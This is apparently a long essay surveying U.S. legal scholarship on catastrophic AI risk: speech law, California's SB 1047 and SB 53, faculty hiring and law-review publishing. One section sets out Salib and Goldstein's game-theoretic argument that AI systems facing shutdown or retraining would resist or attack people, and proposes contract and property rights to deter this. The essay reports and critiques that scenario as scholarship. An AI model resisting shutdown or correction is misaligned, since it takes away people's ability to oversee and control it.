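The First Amendment is a problem for legislatures as well as agencies. Language models mostly produce text, so a law that requires a developer to stop its model from explaining how to make nerve gas may count as a restriction on speech. Courts strike down most laws that restrict speech based on its content. They are even more suspicious of laws that make people get permission before speaking, and a company might describe the licensing system that Arbel and colleagues want as such a law.

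Salib argued in a 2024 article, *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, that nobody with constitutional rights is speaking when a model answers a question. He reasoned that the model has no such rights, its developer never thought of the answer, and the user was only asking. He accepts that the First Amendment still gives the answers some weaker protection, because people have an interest in hearing them. In 2023, Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson had argued that the outputs are generally protected, partly because of the rights of the people who read them.

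The two positions differ most over how strictly a court should review a safety law. On Salib's view, a government would have a good chance of defending a rule against instructions for weapons. On the other view, it might still win, but it would have to show that the rule was narrow and that nothing less restrictive would work. In May 2025, the federal judge in the Character Technologies case said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The case later settled without a final ruling on that question.

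Older cases about computer code suggest that the government can sometimes win even when speech is involved. In 1998 Congress banned tools for breaking the encryption on copyrighted works, expecting physical devices, but pirates used software. Courts had already held that code could be protected expression, yet they upheld the ban on distributing these programs. Laws that only require disclosure aren't automatically safe from free-speech challenges. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech. An AI company could make a similar argument against having to publish a safety plan, though a plan about weapons and cyberattacks looks much less like a political opinion.

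Congress can also override state laws, and courts can strike down those that discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily. The limit enforced by courts is probably weaker than AI companies would like. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs confined in very small spaces, although nearly all the farmers it affected were in other states.

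State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026). Few of these concern catastrophe; the total includes laws on subjects such as deepfakes and biased decision-making. Rubenstein's *Federalism & Algorithms* leaves open whether the resulting patchwork of state laws is desirable.

The federal government has been trying to reduce state regulation of AI. A proposal in Congress to block state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. His administration also released a legislative framework meant to minimise state regulation, which The AI Journal's *When it comes to AI, we need to stop regulating tools* (2026) calls controversial. Neither the order nor the framework can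 override a state law by itself. Congress would have to pass a statute, or a court would have to find that the state law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution.

Scholars also study how the government itself may use AI. On March 26, 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked the Defense Department from treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* says the dispute intensified a debate over whether the executive branch should use language models in autonomous weapons, what rules should apply when it uses them to process intelligence, and who decides what a contract for "any lawful use" permits.

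### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. The bill applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules.

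Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, so it would miss smaller, specialised models that might be equally dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. The first objection is about misspecification, and the second resembles IBM's case for regulating uses of AI.

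Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. One of its three leaders was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former Stanford law professor and California Supreme Court justice. The group reported in June 2025, and three months later Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, also by state senator Scott Wiener. The new law kept the earlier bill's computing threshold but dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement. New York enacted its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

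The Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 was an early test of these laws. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI reported the intrusion to the EU's AI Office, while recent assessments suggest that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. One difficulty is that the intrusion happened during an internal test, while legislators have mostly been thinking of products on the market.

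Scholars clearly had access to the people who wrote these laws, but their influence on the text is harder to show. An affiliate of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, and Salib is a law and policy adviser to the Center. Cuéllar had a much more direct role in what became SB 53, but he was already a prominent judge and scholar from outside this field. Winter, who advised on the European code of practice, is a clearer example of someone from the field taking part.

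The contents of the laws are weak evidence that scholars influenced them. SB 53 provides for an annual review of its frontier-model definition, as *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends, but legislators have long put review clauses into statutes. SB 53 does not include the more distinctive proposals, such as licensing and Weil's punitive damages. If scholars have influenced legislation so far, it has probably been by advising on definitions and procedures.

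### Private-law rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider future AI systems that can do most human work, make long-term plans, and have goals that differ from people's. They argue that such systems would be less likely to attack people if the law let them make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them. The argument doesn't require the systems to be conscious.

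The argument starts from current law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. A company will want to shut down or retrain a system that shares only some of its goals, since a system that shares 80 percent of them is worth much more to the company than one that shares 40 percent. The system can't achieve its own goals if it is shut down or retrained, so it has a reason to resist. That gives the company, and perhaps the government, a stronger reason to shut it down.

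The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off with peace. The table shows invented payoffs for the AI system, and people face the same choice with the same payoffs.

| The AI system's choice | If people keep the peace | If people attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 4 | 1 |
| Keep the peace, with no right to trade | 3 | 0 |
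| Keep the peace, with a right to trade | 10 | 0 |

In Salib and Goldstein's model, attacking is the better choice without trade, whatever the other side does. Threatening an AI system with punishment changes little, because it already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would work. People couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more powerful, and anything the system gained from the right would be a loss for people.

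Contracts can leave both people and AI systems better off. For example, people might give a system computing power to use for its own purposes in return for a cure for a cancer. Salib and Goldstein rely on a very large number of ordinary deals, each small enough for a court to enforce, rather than a peace treaty, which nobody would be left to enforce after a breach. An attack would end this trade, so both sides would gain more from peace than from victory. Property rights let the system keep what it earns, and the right to sue protects those earnings. Salib and Goldstein think political rights, such as voting, are probably unnecessary.

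In the table, trade raises the payoff for mutual peace from 3 to 10. The system now does better by keeping the peace if it expects people to do the same, but it still does better by attacking if it is sure they will attack. With these numbers, it should keep the peace if it thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that people will. Trade therefore makes peace much easier to sustain, but each side still needs some confidence in the other.

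Salib and Goldstein also think rights would make legal duties more effective, because a system with money and contracts has something to lose. O'Keefe and colleagues propose duties without rights, which depend more on training than on punishment. Their proposal would be more vulnerable if the training failed, which is the situation Salib and Goldstein address.

The strongest objection is that people may eventually have too little to offer. Salib and Goldstein reply with the economic principle of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs, and it also needs some records checked. Checking them is worth $50 and would take the system one hour or a person five hours. The system is better at both tasks, but it should still pay a person to check the records so that it can spend that hour designing drugs.

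This shows that trade could continue, but not that it would be valuable enough to prevent conflict. The person in the example earns less than $10 an hour. If the system could cheaply run another copy of itself to check the records, it wouldn't need the person. If the payoff from peaceful trade in the table fell below 4, attacking would again be the system's better choice whatever people did.

Trade could also make the system richer and more powerful, so an attack would become easier while people had less to sell it. Salib and Goldstein answer that in cases where the rights make a difference, the expected effect is good. That is plausible while AI systems are only moderately powerful and need a lot from people, but much less convincing once they could take what they want at little risk. By then, a government might also find it hard to withdraw the rights.

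## Getting a faculty post

American law schools hire roughly a hundred new tenure-track professors a year across all subjects. Several of their 2026 advertisements ask for people to cover procedure, tax or business law, and none of those mentions AI. Someone who wants to write about catastrophic AI risk therefore has to persuade a school that is looking for a teacher of another subject, such as torts or antitrust, and this is easiest for candidates who specialize in that subject.

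### The size of the market

Sarah Lawsky, a law professor at the University of Illinois, has compiled reports of entry-level hiring since 2006. As of May 31, her 2026 report listed 105 tenure-track hires at 75 schools, according to TaxProf Blog's *Prof. Lawsky’s Entry-Level Hiring Report (2025-2026)*. A later version lists 108, according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Lawsky updates Entry-Level Law School Hiring Report*. Schools hired an average of 76 people a year from 2014 to 2021 and 122 a year from 2022 to 2025. The May total is 14 percent below the 2022–2025 average but well above the earlier one.

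The market has swung much further than that. ABA Journal's *Fewer entry-level law profs hired for tenure-track jobs this year* reported that Lawsky counted 167 hires in 2008 and only 62 in 2017. People entering law school can't know how strong the market will be when they graduate, let alone when they apply for faculty posts.

Lawsky relies on people to tell her about hires, so early totals can mislead. On April 30, Leiter (2026), in *The collapse of the lateral market in law schools during 2025-26*, saw about 50 entry-level hires on Lawsky's spreadsheet and called that "way down", but warned that the list was probably incomplete. The number of hires listed had doubled a month later.

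Brian Leiter was more worried about lateral hiring, in which professors move from one school to another. He counted about thirty moves, compared with more than 100 the year before. By June 1 his count had risen but was still half the previous year's total, according to Leiter Reports' *Lawsky’s Entry-Level Hiring Report for 25-26* (2026). He blames the Trump administration's conflict with universities, which left schools unsure of their funding. One reader replied that a single year's change means little without a longer average. Leiter's explanation is plausible, though the hiring totals can't confirm it. Experienced professors cost more, so a school short of money might put off hiring them first.

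Looser accreditation rules could also reduce demand. The American Bar Association council that accredits law schools has voted to relax its standard on courses taught by full-time faculty, according to Law360's *ABA Council Backs Law School Course, Faculty Rule Changes*. If schools respond by giving more courses to part-time teachers, they will need fewer professors.

Nobody seems to publish a count of technology law hires, and it would be hard to make one because a professor hired to teach torts may write mostly about AI. Tax hiring gives some idea of how few posts a single subject offers. Tax is a standard part of the curriculum, but in 2023 Lawsky's list included four entry-level tax hires, according to TaxProf Blog's *Law School Entry-Level Faculty Hiring Is Down 26%*.

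Competition for posts can change quickly. In 2023, entry-level hiring fell by 26 percent while the number of applicants in the main national register rose by 28 percent, so there were about 42 percent fewer hires per registered applicant than in 2022. For a candidate who waited from 2022 to 2023 to finish a better paper, the weaker market may have outweighed the benefit of the improved paper.

The odds also depend on where a candidate studied. In many years Harvard, Yale, Stanford, Chicago, NYU and Columbia together produce as many as half of the new hires. But Leiter points out that more than 80 percent of the Chicago alumni on the market this year got jobs, whereas in most years a quarter or fewer of NYU's candidates do. He attributes NYU's low rate to the large number of people it sends onto the market. Applicants should ask their own school what share of its candidates found posts, because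 a school can have many alumni in teaching even if most of its candidates fail to get jobs.

### What people do before they are competitive

Lawsky also records whether new professors have a second degree, a fellowship or a judicial clerkship. *So You Want to Be an Environmental Law Professor* used her data to study the people who got their first tenure-track posts in environmental law between 2011 and 2022. Of these, 81 percent had held a fellowship or visiting assistant professorship, 79 percent had a degree beyond their first law degree, and 44 percent had clerked for a judge.

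Environmental law is a reasonable comparison because it is also a specialism that depends on technical evidence and has close ties to policy. But its professors may be unusually likely to have second degrees, since environmental lawyers have an obvious reason to study science or public policy. The figures also cover only successful candidates. The 81 percent figure suggests that applying without a fellowship is now unusual, but it doesn't show how much a fellowship improves a candidate's chances, because many unsuccessful candidates probably had one too.

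New environmental law professors took about nine years on average to go from a law degree to a tenure-track job. The gaps ranged from two to 24 years, and five was the most common. Planning finances around the short end of that range would be risky for a student.

### Two fellowships for this field

Donors and one law school have recently created fellowships for people who want to teach law and write about advanced AI. LawAI took applications for its Law & AI Academic Fellowship until July 31, 2026. The other fellowship is at the University of Alabama School of Law, where Yonathan Arbel leads the AI programme. The school's *AI Risk Governance Fellow* describes a job meant to prepare junior scholars for the teaching market and help establish a new field of scholarship.

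| | LawAI | Alabama | Ordinary university fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two years, with a possible third | One year, with a possible second | Usually one to three years |
| Pay | $130,000 a year | "Nationally competitive", no figure | Varies by school |
| Teaching | None required | No stated load, but applicants must show promise as teachers | Usually required |
| Subject | Law of transformative AI, broadly defined | Law and AI safety | Usually the fellow's choice |
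| Support | Academic mentor, practice interviews, research assistants, at least $5,000 a year for academic travel | Research support, no figure | Varies by school |
| Place | Mostly remote, with at least a month a year in Washington or Cambridge | The law school | The law school |

LawAI's terms are generous. The salary is only $15,000 below the minimum that one New York law school advertised this year for full-time professors, and fellows can spend most of their time writing. LawAI's topics include liability, biosecurity, tax and labour law, and it promises fellows control over their conclusions. It also offers $5,000 a year for professional development and will pay for database access and editing.

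Having no teaching duties leaves fellows more time to write, but law schools are hiring teachers. LawAI suggests that fellows look for courses to teach and says its affiliates may be able to help, though it doesn't guarantee this. A fellow should probably accept one course in a standard subject and decline a second.

LawAI fellows may also find it harder to meet professors outside the field, because they will mostly work remotely, for an organisation whose contacts already take AI risk seriously. A fellow based at a university, as Alabama's is, can have lunch with people who teach contracts and civil procedure and ask them to read a draft. LawAI encourages its fellows to spend time in residence at a university, which would help them meet such people and get library access.

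The main weakness of Alabama's offer is that the contract lasts only one year. Schools hire almost a year ahead, with applications due in August for jobs that start the following summer. To avoid a gap in employment, a fellow who arrived in August 2026 would have to apply that same month, before writing anything there. Renewal for a second year would let the fellow apply in August 2027 with a year's work finished. Candidates should therefore ask how likely renewal is and when the school decides.

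An ordinary fellowship may still be the better choice for some people. Peter Salib held one at Harvard before Houston hired him. LawAI and Alabama both call their fellowships inaugural, so neither has a record of placing people in teaching jobs. Applicants to an established programme can ask where its last ten fellows went, and hiring committees will recognise its name. But some temporary posts exist mainly to cover classes. In March 2026 The Faculty Lounge (2026) listed a visiting assistant professorship at Tulsa for one school year, and visiting jobs teaching civil procedure at Memphis and Connecticut. Anyone considering such a post should ask how many hours a week it leaves for research.

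### The forms and the courses

Most entry-level hiring goes through services run by the Association of American Law Schools (AALS). Candidates pay $290 to join its Faculty Appointments Register (FAR), though AALS may waive the fee for people who can't afford it. They enter their education, selected publications, clerkships, teaching experience and the courses they would like to teach. Participating schools receive this as a one-page form. According to a first-hand account on the blog smithblawg, the form may be the main or only document a committee reads before choosing whom to interview.

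Candidates can also apply directly to a school. In a notice in The Faculty Lounge's *Hiring Announcement* (2026), Brooklyn Law School sought at least three professors to start on July 1, 2027, at $145,000 to $250,000 depending on experience and rank. Candidates could apply through the FAR or send a cover letter, C.V. and research agenda to the chair of the appointments committee. The posts were open to both new and experienced professors, so beginners could be competing with people who had taught for years.

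Brooklyn said it would consider any field but especially wanted people in civil procedure, criminal procedure, contracts and business law, including antitrust and securities regulation. A candidate who listed "AI law" and "emerging technologies" as teaching interests would give the committee little reason to interview them. Someone who writes about whether AI companies may lawfully agree to slow down could offer to teach antitrust, and someone who studies how directors control an AI company could offer business associations, the basic course on partnerships and corporations.

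Other schools are harder to match. Northern Kentucky advertised for someone to teach federal income tax, business tax, trusts and estates, and legal writing, according to The Faculty Lounge's *Law Faculty Hiring*. Few people who write about catastrophic AI risk could credibly offer to teach all of these subjects. Being unable to teach a course the school needs is probably one of the most common reasons for rejection, and a brilliant paper won't make up for it. A student who already knows she wants this career can reduce the problem by working in an ordinary field of law before she applies. For example, a few years of commercial litigation would make it believable that she could teach civil procedure.

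### The research agenda and the job talk

A research agenda is a short document in which candidates describe the articles they have written, the ones they plan to write, and what connects them. The committee wants to know whether a candidate will still be publishing in six years, when the school decides on tenure.

Catastrophic AI risk makes that question harder to answer. A sceptical professor may ask what the candidate will write about if AI progress slows, or if Congress passes a law that settles the issue. One solution is to build the agenda around a legal problem that AI makes worse but didn't create, such as how tort law should deal with harm too large for anyone to pay for. That agenda covers Weil's questions about AI, as well as reactor accidents, dam failures and toxic waste. A committee that thinks human extinction is far-fetched can still see that the agenda would support a career's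 worth of articles.

Schools that like the application usually hold a short screening interview and then invite the candidate to campus for a "callback". In the job talk, the candidate presents a paper to the faculty and answers questions. Most of the audience will work in other fields, and many will vote on the hire. The programme for the SEALS (2026) conference, a meeting of law schools with a workshop for aspiring professors, covers these stages and negotiations after an offer.

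A job-talk paper therefore needs to try to change or explain an existing body of law. Two hypothetical papers about the Hugging Face intrusion illustrate this. "Governing Rogue AI" describes the incident, surveys the risks of losing control, and recommends licensing, an international treaty and stronger liability. "Financial Loss Without Physical Damage in the Age of AI Agents" examines whether the rule that usually bars negligence claims for purely financial loss should apply when a company's agents break into another company's computers.

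"Governing Rogue AI" deals with the larger problem, which its author may well care about more. But the torts professor in the audience will find the liability section thin, and the international lawyer will say the same about the treaty. Nobody in the room is responsible for judging the whole, so the candidate may get polite questions and no offer. The torts professor can argue with the paper on financial loss and say whether its author has understood the cases, and her colleagues will probably trust her opinion. The author can explain the stakes in the introduction and return to them when someone asks why the rule matters.

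This creates some tension with the specialist fellowships. LawAI says it looks for people whose research interests suit changes at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution, and who want their research to be more than theoretical. A hiring committee may prefer a narrower question, and the more prestigious schools tend to value theory. A fellow can satisfy both, since nearly every topic on LawAI's list belongs to a field of law, but the article that most impresses a LawAI mentor may not be the best one to present at a law school.

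### References

Alabama asks fellowship applicants for the names of two referees or copies of their letters, and law schools hiring for permanent posts also want to hear from people who know the candidate's work. The field is so small that the obvious referees all know one another. A candidate with letters from three LawAI affiliates could be excellent, but a committee that has never heard of the organisation can't tell whether the referees admire the work or just agree with the candidate about the danger of AI.

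A letter from someone with no stake in AI safety is much more useful than a letter from someone in the field. If an established torts scholar writes that the paper is right about financial loss, and that she had never thought about AI before reading it, the committee can rely on a reputation it already knows. To get such a letter, the candidate has to start early. She might send a draft to scholars whose articles she cites, present it at a general torts workshop, or ask a former professor to read it. Even a critical reader can become a good referee if the next draft answers the criticism.

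### Changing subject from inside

Gabriel Weil worked on climate policy and climate law before moving to AI through a summer fellowship that paired him with a technical mentor, so he didn't have to persuade a hiring committee to take an interest in AI catastrophe.

Weil's earlier subject prepared him well. Climate economists worry about companies that profit from activities that harm other people, and they usually propose making the companies pay, for instance through a carbon tax. His proposal for punitive damages applies much the same reasoning to AI developers. He also teaches torts, so his new research fits a course that every law school has to offer. He lacked technical knowledge, but a mentor can supply a good deal of that in a summer by explaining how developers train and test models and pointing out which of a lawyer's assumptions are wrong.

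Professors who change subject like this keep their salary while they learn. They can write one article about AI, see how colleagues respond, and return to their old field if it fails. The 2023 meeting in San Francisco let several established professors try the subject with little commitment, and a professor today could do something similar at one of LawAI's workshops.

The main drawback of entering the field is the time it takes. An assistant professor who spends a summer studying machine learning isn't finishing the climate article that the tenure committee expected. It's also harder than usual now to move to a school with more colleagues in the field, given how few professors moved last year.

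Weil's career suggests that a student could get hired in an established field and turn to AI afterwards, instead of taking a specialist fellowship. This widens the choice of posts and makes the application easier to understand. It also delays the AI work by years, and some people who plan to switch will stay in their original field, such as environmental law. A compromise is to write one article in the established field and another that applies it to AI, so that the hiring committee can see both before it makes an offer.

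### One candidate's calendar

Suppose a candidate, Ana, finishes her law degree in May 2023. She clerks for a year, then joins a firm in September 2024, where she defends manufacturers in product liability cases. She applies for the LawAI fellowship in July 2026 and starts it in January 2027. The 2028 dates in the table assume that the hiring calendar stays roughly as it was in 2026, and the months for campus visits are a guess.

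| Date | What Ana does |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | Starts her two-year fellowship |
| January to October 2027 | Writes an article on when courts should treat an AI model as a product |
| August 2027 | Attends a workshop for aspiring professors, a year before she applies |
| November 2027 to May 2028 | Drafts her job-talk paper on financial loss and sends it to torts scholars |
| Spring 2028 | Teaches a products liability class at a nearby law school |
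| June 2028 | Opens her FAR profile and pays $290 |
| Early August 2028 | Submits the form in time for the first distribution to schools |
| Mid-August 2028 | Reads the new job advertisements and writes to schools that need torts or commercial law |
| Mid-September 2028 | Has screening interviews by video |
| October to December 2028 | Visits the schools that call her back and gives her job talk |
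| January 2029 | Reaches the end of her two years |
| July 2029 | Starts as an assistant professor |

Ana goes to the workshop a year early because the workshops are held only weeks before interviews. In 2026, law schools hosted regional workshops in six areas from August 5 to 14 and held interviews at a virtual conference from September 16 to 18, according to TaxProf Blog's *Pathways to Law Teaching Regional Workshops* (2026). One of the workshops, which CWL's *Upcoming Events* lists as free to registered attendees, included a panel on building a scholarly record and preparing a job-talk article. A candidate who first attends in August can't build that record before the September interviews. Lawsky spoke on hiring trends at a separate AALS workshop on August 6, according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Lawsky delivers talk on law school hiring at AALS Candidates Workshop*.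 Information about hiring trends is also more useful to someone who can still decide to wait.

By June 2028, Ana has already done most of what will decide her chances. If she has spent the fellowship writing about AI governance in general, she can't produce a paper grounded in an established field of law by September. If only people at LawAI have read her work, she has two months to find a referee elsewhere. Her years at the firm help with the remaining problem of what to teach, since she can offer products liability and torts and defend that choice in an interview.

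If she applied in August 2027 instead, she would have been at LawAI for only seven months, with one article unfinished and no job-talk paper. Waiting a year gives her 19 months before the deadline.

Ana's January start leaves a gap of about six months between the fellowship and the new job. LawAI says it may extend a fellowship by a year for people who need longer to get a post, if their work is strong and it has the money, so Ana should ask about this well before the interviews. LawAI may also let her start as late as September 2027. The fellowship would then run until September 2029, which would close the gap but give her eight months less to write before she applies.

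If all goes well, Ana will start teaching six years after her law degree, about a year longer than the most common gap in environmental law and three years shorter than the average. If no school makes her an offer, she could spend a third year at LawAI and try again in August 2029 for a job starting in July 2030. She would then have a second finished article and some experience of the questions, and the market might be quite different.

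## Publishing the work

Ana, the hypothetical candidate, finishes her first article in October 2027 and wants a journal to accept it by June 2028, when she fills in her form for hiring committees. In the United States, law students will decide whether to publish it. They will probably know her name and employer, and she can submit the article to dozens of journals at once.

### How a law review accepts an article

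Legal publishing differs from the rest of academia in four ways, according to Friedman's *Fixing Law Reviews* (2018). Students choose the articles, experts seldom review them first, editors can usually see who the author is, and authors may submit to many journals at once. In most other fields, authors submit a paper to one journal at a time.

Authors submit mainly through online services such as Scholastica. In 2025, 747 law reviews used it, including 195 general journals and 542 specialist ones, according to Scholastica's *Law Review Submission Insights* (2026). Many journals close for part of the year and reopen around February 1 or August 1. About a third of the year's submissions arrived in the six weeks after February 1, and about a fifth in the six weeks after August 1. Friedman earlier put the combined share of the two periods at 80 percent or higher, but it is now just over half.

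Spring is still the safer season to submit. TaxProf Blog's *Resources for Authors Submitting Law Review Articles in the Fall 2025 Cycle* (2025) lists 195 main journals, and 25 of them, including those at Duke, Georgetown and Northwestern, said they would not open for submissions until early 2026. Ana will have missed the autumn season anyway, so she should submit on February 1, 2028.

An author should hear fairly soon. In 2025, journals on Scholastica took an average of 19 days to accept an article and 47 to reject one. They issued 14 rejections for every acceptance, but that ratio understates an article's chance of being published because it counts decisions, not articles. An author who sends one article to 45 journals and receives three offers and 42 rejections matches the ratio and still gets published.

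Suppose a low-ranked journal makes Ana an offer on February 20 and gives her a week to answer. She can write to every journal she would prefer, say that she has an offer, and ask for a decision before it expires. Law professors call this an expedite request. The University of Chicago Law Review's *Submissions to The Law Review* asks authors to name the journal that made the offer and give the deadline's date and time. If a better journal then accepts the article, Ana can use that offer to request a faster decision from a third.

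Some journals limit this practice. According to its *Submit Articles & Essays*, California Law Review normally gives authors 24 hours to decide on an offer, but an author who has asked it to hurry must accept on the phone. Ana should therefore ask California to hurry only if she would be happy to publish there.

Friedman thinks authors should have to accept the first offer they get. He argues that the present system makes careful reading almost impossible. At a journal with 2,000 submissions and five articles editors, each editor has 400 to read in the first round, and most arrive in two waves. Lower-ranked journals also spend much of their time choosing articles that they then lose.

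The system helps scholars with an unusual subject, because an offer from one interested group of students, at any journal on the list, can get the article read at better journals. Salib made a similar point in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), saying that under peer review a good argument for an unfashionable idea can be very hard to publish because all the available reviewers already oppose it. He weakly favours leaving the choice to students, though he has never had to publish under peer review and admits that he may be defending what he is used to.

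### The author's school and reputation

Editors admit that an author's credentials influence them. Jason Nance and Dylan Steinberg surveyed more than 150 law reviews in 2005 and 2006. The author trait that counted most in an article's favour was being highly influential in the field, according to TaxProf Blog's *What Are Law Review Articles Editors Looking For?* (2006). In a 2007 survey by Leah Christensen and Julie Oseid, a majority of editors at nearly every tier of school said that the author's law school influenced them. Editors with hundreds of manuscripts to read have a reason to use such shortcuts.

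Law professors use the term "letterhead bias" for law reviews' tendency to judge an article partly by its author's school. *Letterhead Bias and Blind Review* repeats a story about a University of Kentucky professor who sent an article to 50 law reviews and got no offers. While visiting at William and Mary, she sent it out again on that school's letterhead and received five inquiries in the first week.

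The same essay, by a business law professor at Angelo State University, tries to measure the bias. Few law reviews hide authors' names from the editors who read submissions, and the essay compares the rank of the authors' schools at those journals with the rank at similar journals that show names. If editors favour prestigious schools, the journals that show names should publish authors from noticeably higher-ranked schools. The average author's school ranked 55.2 at the anonymous journals of UC Irvine and the University of Washington, almost the same as the 54.2 at the comparison journals.

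This is weak evidence against the bias. Harvard, Stanford and Yale also review anonymously, but no other journal is prestigious enough for a fair comparison, so the result comes from only two journals and their four neighbours. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate bias. The editors' answers seem more convincing, although they don't show how many articles the bias affects.

Law reviews also publish many articles by their own schools' professors. A study of top-50 journals, described in Times Higher Education, found that these professors made up 7.7 percent of authors on average, rising to 20 percent at Harvard and 24 percent at Virginia. Harvard's figure suggests that hiding names isn't enough to prevent favoritism, perhaps because students know what their own teachers are writing. Some of those articles would surely have been accepted anyway. But The Harvard Crimson's *Despite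 Alternatives, Student-Run Law Reviews Here to Stay* cites a study by Albert Yoon, which found that articles by a journal's own faculty get fewer citations on average. That would be surprising if editors held insiders to the same standard.

Politics may also affect which articles editors accept. Three University of Chicago professors used political donations to compare the politics of authors and editors at 15 top law reviews over 20 years. They found strong evidence that editors favour authors who share their views, according to ABA Journal's *Does ideology influence editors' law review picks?*. It's hard to say whether this helps or hurts articles on catastrophic AI risk, which isn't clearly associated with either major American party.

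A scholar at a think tank or a lower-ranked school has good reason to try journals that review submissions anonymously, which now include the NYU Law Review, according to its *For Authors* page. Anonymity offers limited protection if the author has already posted a draft, because an editor can find it by searching for the title.

### Where the main articles have appeared

The table lists nine articles on catastrophic AI risk or closely related questions. Earlier sections discuss all but two of them. Chinmayi Sharma's article proposes licensing, training and malpractice standards for AI engineers, like those for other professions, and Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* lists the ways existing law falls short when AI systems act on people's behalf.

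| Article | Author | Year | Journal | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Black Swans* | Kolt | 2024 | Washington University Law Review | General |
| *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* | Salib | 2024 | Washington University Law Review | General |
| *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* | Arbel, Tokson and Lin | 2024 | Arizona State Law Journal | General |
| *Existential Advocacy* | Bliss | 2024 | Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics | Specialist |
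| *AI's Hippocratic Oath* | Sharma | 2025 | Washington University Law Review | General |
| *Law-Following AI* | O'Keefe and colleagues | 2025 | Fordham Law Review | General |
| *AI Rights for Human Safety* | Salib and Goldstein | 2026 | Virginia Law Review | General |
| *Governing AI Agents* | Kolt | Due 2026 | Notre Dame Law Review | General |
| *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* | Weil | Due 2027 | Oregon Law Review | General |

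Eight of the nine articles are in general law reviews, even though Scholastica serves nearly three times as many specialist journals. Authors probably try the general ones first because colleagues in every field know them. Students at six general law reviews have accepted at least one article, so the subject doesn't rule an article out. Salib said on the AXRP podcast that he had expected *AI Rights for Human Safety* to be accepted by an unremarkable journal or none at all, and he took Virginia's offer as a sign that law students are interested in these questions.

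Three of the articles are in the *Washington University Law Review*, but its current student editors may not be interested in a fourth. Salib's and Sharma's are both in volume 102, so the same year's students may have chosen both, and those students have since graduated.

The table doesn't show how hard these articles were to place, because rejections are private. An article in a middling journal may have gone to 60 others first, or its author may have accepted the first decent offer. The table also doesn't show how many articles on the subject were never accepted by a journal.

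The table is also weak evidence of how editors treat newcomers. Every article in it has an author with ties to LawAI or to the 2023 San Francisco meeting, partly because these are the articles that scholars in the field cite. An unknown author with the same argument might have done worse, and a good article by someone outside these groups might be missing from the table.

### What student editors can't check

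Friedman notes that law reviews choose most of their articles in the spring of their student editors' second year, when the editors have taken little beyond the required first-year courses. They can probably follow an argument about negligence but are much less likely to know whether an experiment really shows that AI models resist retraining.

Friedman cites critics who have long made this complaint about articles that use economics or statistics. One editor in his survey expected to publish fewer data-heavy articles because the team lacked the time, and usually the training, to verify the data. Many journals ask professors for advice on technical manuscripts, but in an older survey some editors described certain professors' desks as "black holes".

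Large committees may help a little. According to Stanford Law Review's *Article Submissions*, the whole articles committee reads every piece the journal accepts. Salib believes that around 60 members discuss and vote on articles at Harvard, so a member who happens to know game theory can advise the rest.

Student editors are better at checking footnotes than at judging technical research. They can confirm that a cited paper reports a certain result, but they usually can't tell whether the experiment was well designed. An article whose footnotes are all accurate could therefore still depend on a technical mistake.

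Authors can compensate by using evidence that student editors can check without knowing any computer science. For example, Salib and Goldstein cite a survey in which thousands of AI researchers put the chance that people lose control of advanced AI, with results as bad as extinction, at about 19 percent on average. The survey shows that the concern is respectable, but the researchers could be wrong.

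Another option is to write with someone from a different discipline. Salib has written with Goldstein, a philosopher, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* had computer scientists among its authors. This is still unusual in law, where, as Salib observed, most articles have one author.

Authors can also present drafts to other professors. Salib and Goldstein thank workshop participants at Fordham, Maryland, two Oxford institutes and the Center for AI Safety. When Salib presented an earlier paper, on whether AI systems would want to improve themselves, he spent most of his time persuading law professors that such systems could have goals at all. The Fordham faculty went straight to whether the payoffs in the newer paper's game theory tables were right, which few student editors could have checked.

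Matthew Sag's annual roundtable offers more specialised criticism. According to Emory Law's *Legal Scholars Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence 2026 Call for Papers*, the organisers choose commentators for their expertise, all participants read every paper, and Emory pays reasonable travel costs within the United States. Applicants had to send a nearly complete draft by February 15 for a meeting on April 9 and 10. Those dates suit the autumn submission season better than the spring one. If the 2028 meeting falls at the same time of year, Ana can't wait for its comments and still have an acceptance by June.

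Workshops aren't a full substitute for peer review, because the author can ignore the criticism and the editors may never hear it. Readers should therefore check these articles' technical claims for themselves, even when the journal is prestigious.

### How long the wait is

O'Keefe and colleagues released *Law-Following AI* as a working paper in May 2025, and the *Fordham Law Review* printed it that autumn. The gap of four to six months is short, but it doesn't include the time before the student editors accepted the article. O'Keefe's announcement of the working paper already said that Fordham would publish it in the fall, so he and his colleagues had probably submitted it in the spring season and finished a full draft before that. O'Keefe's first forum posts on the idea were about three years old by then.

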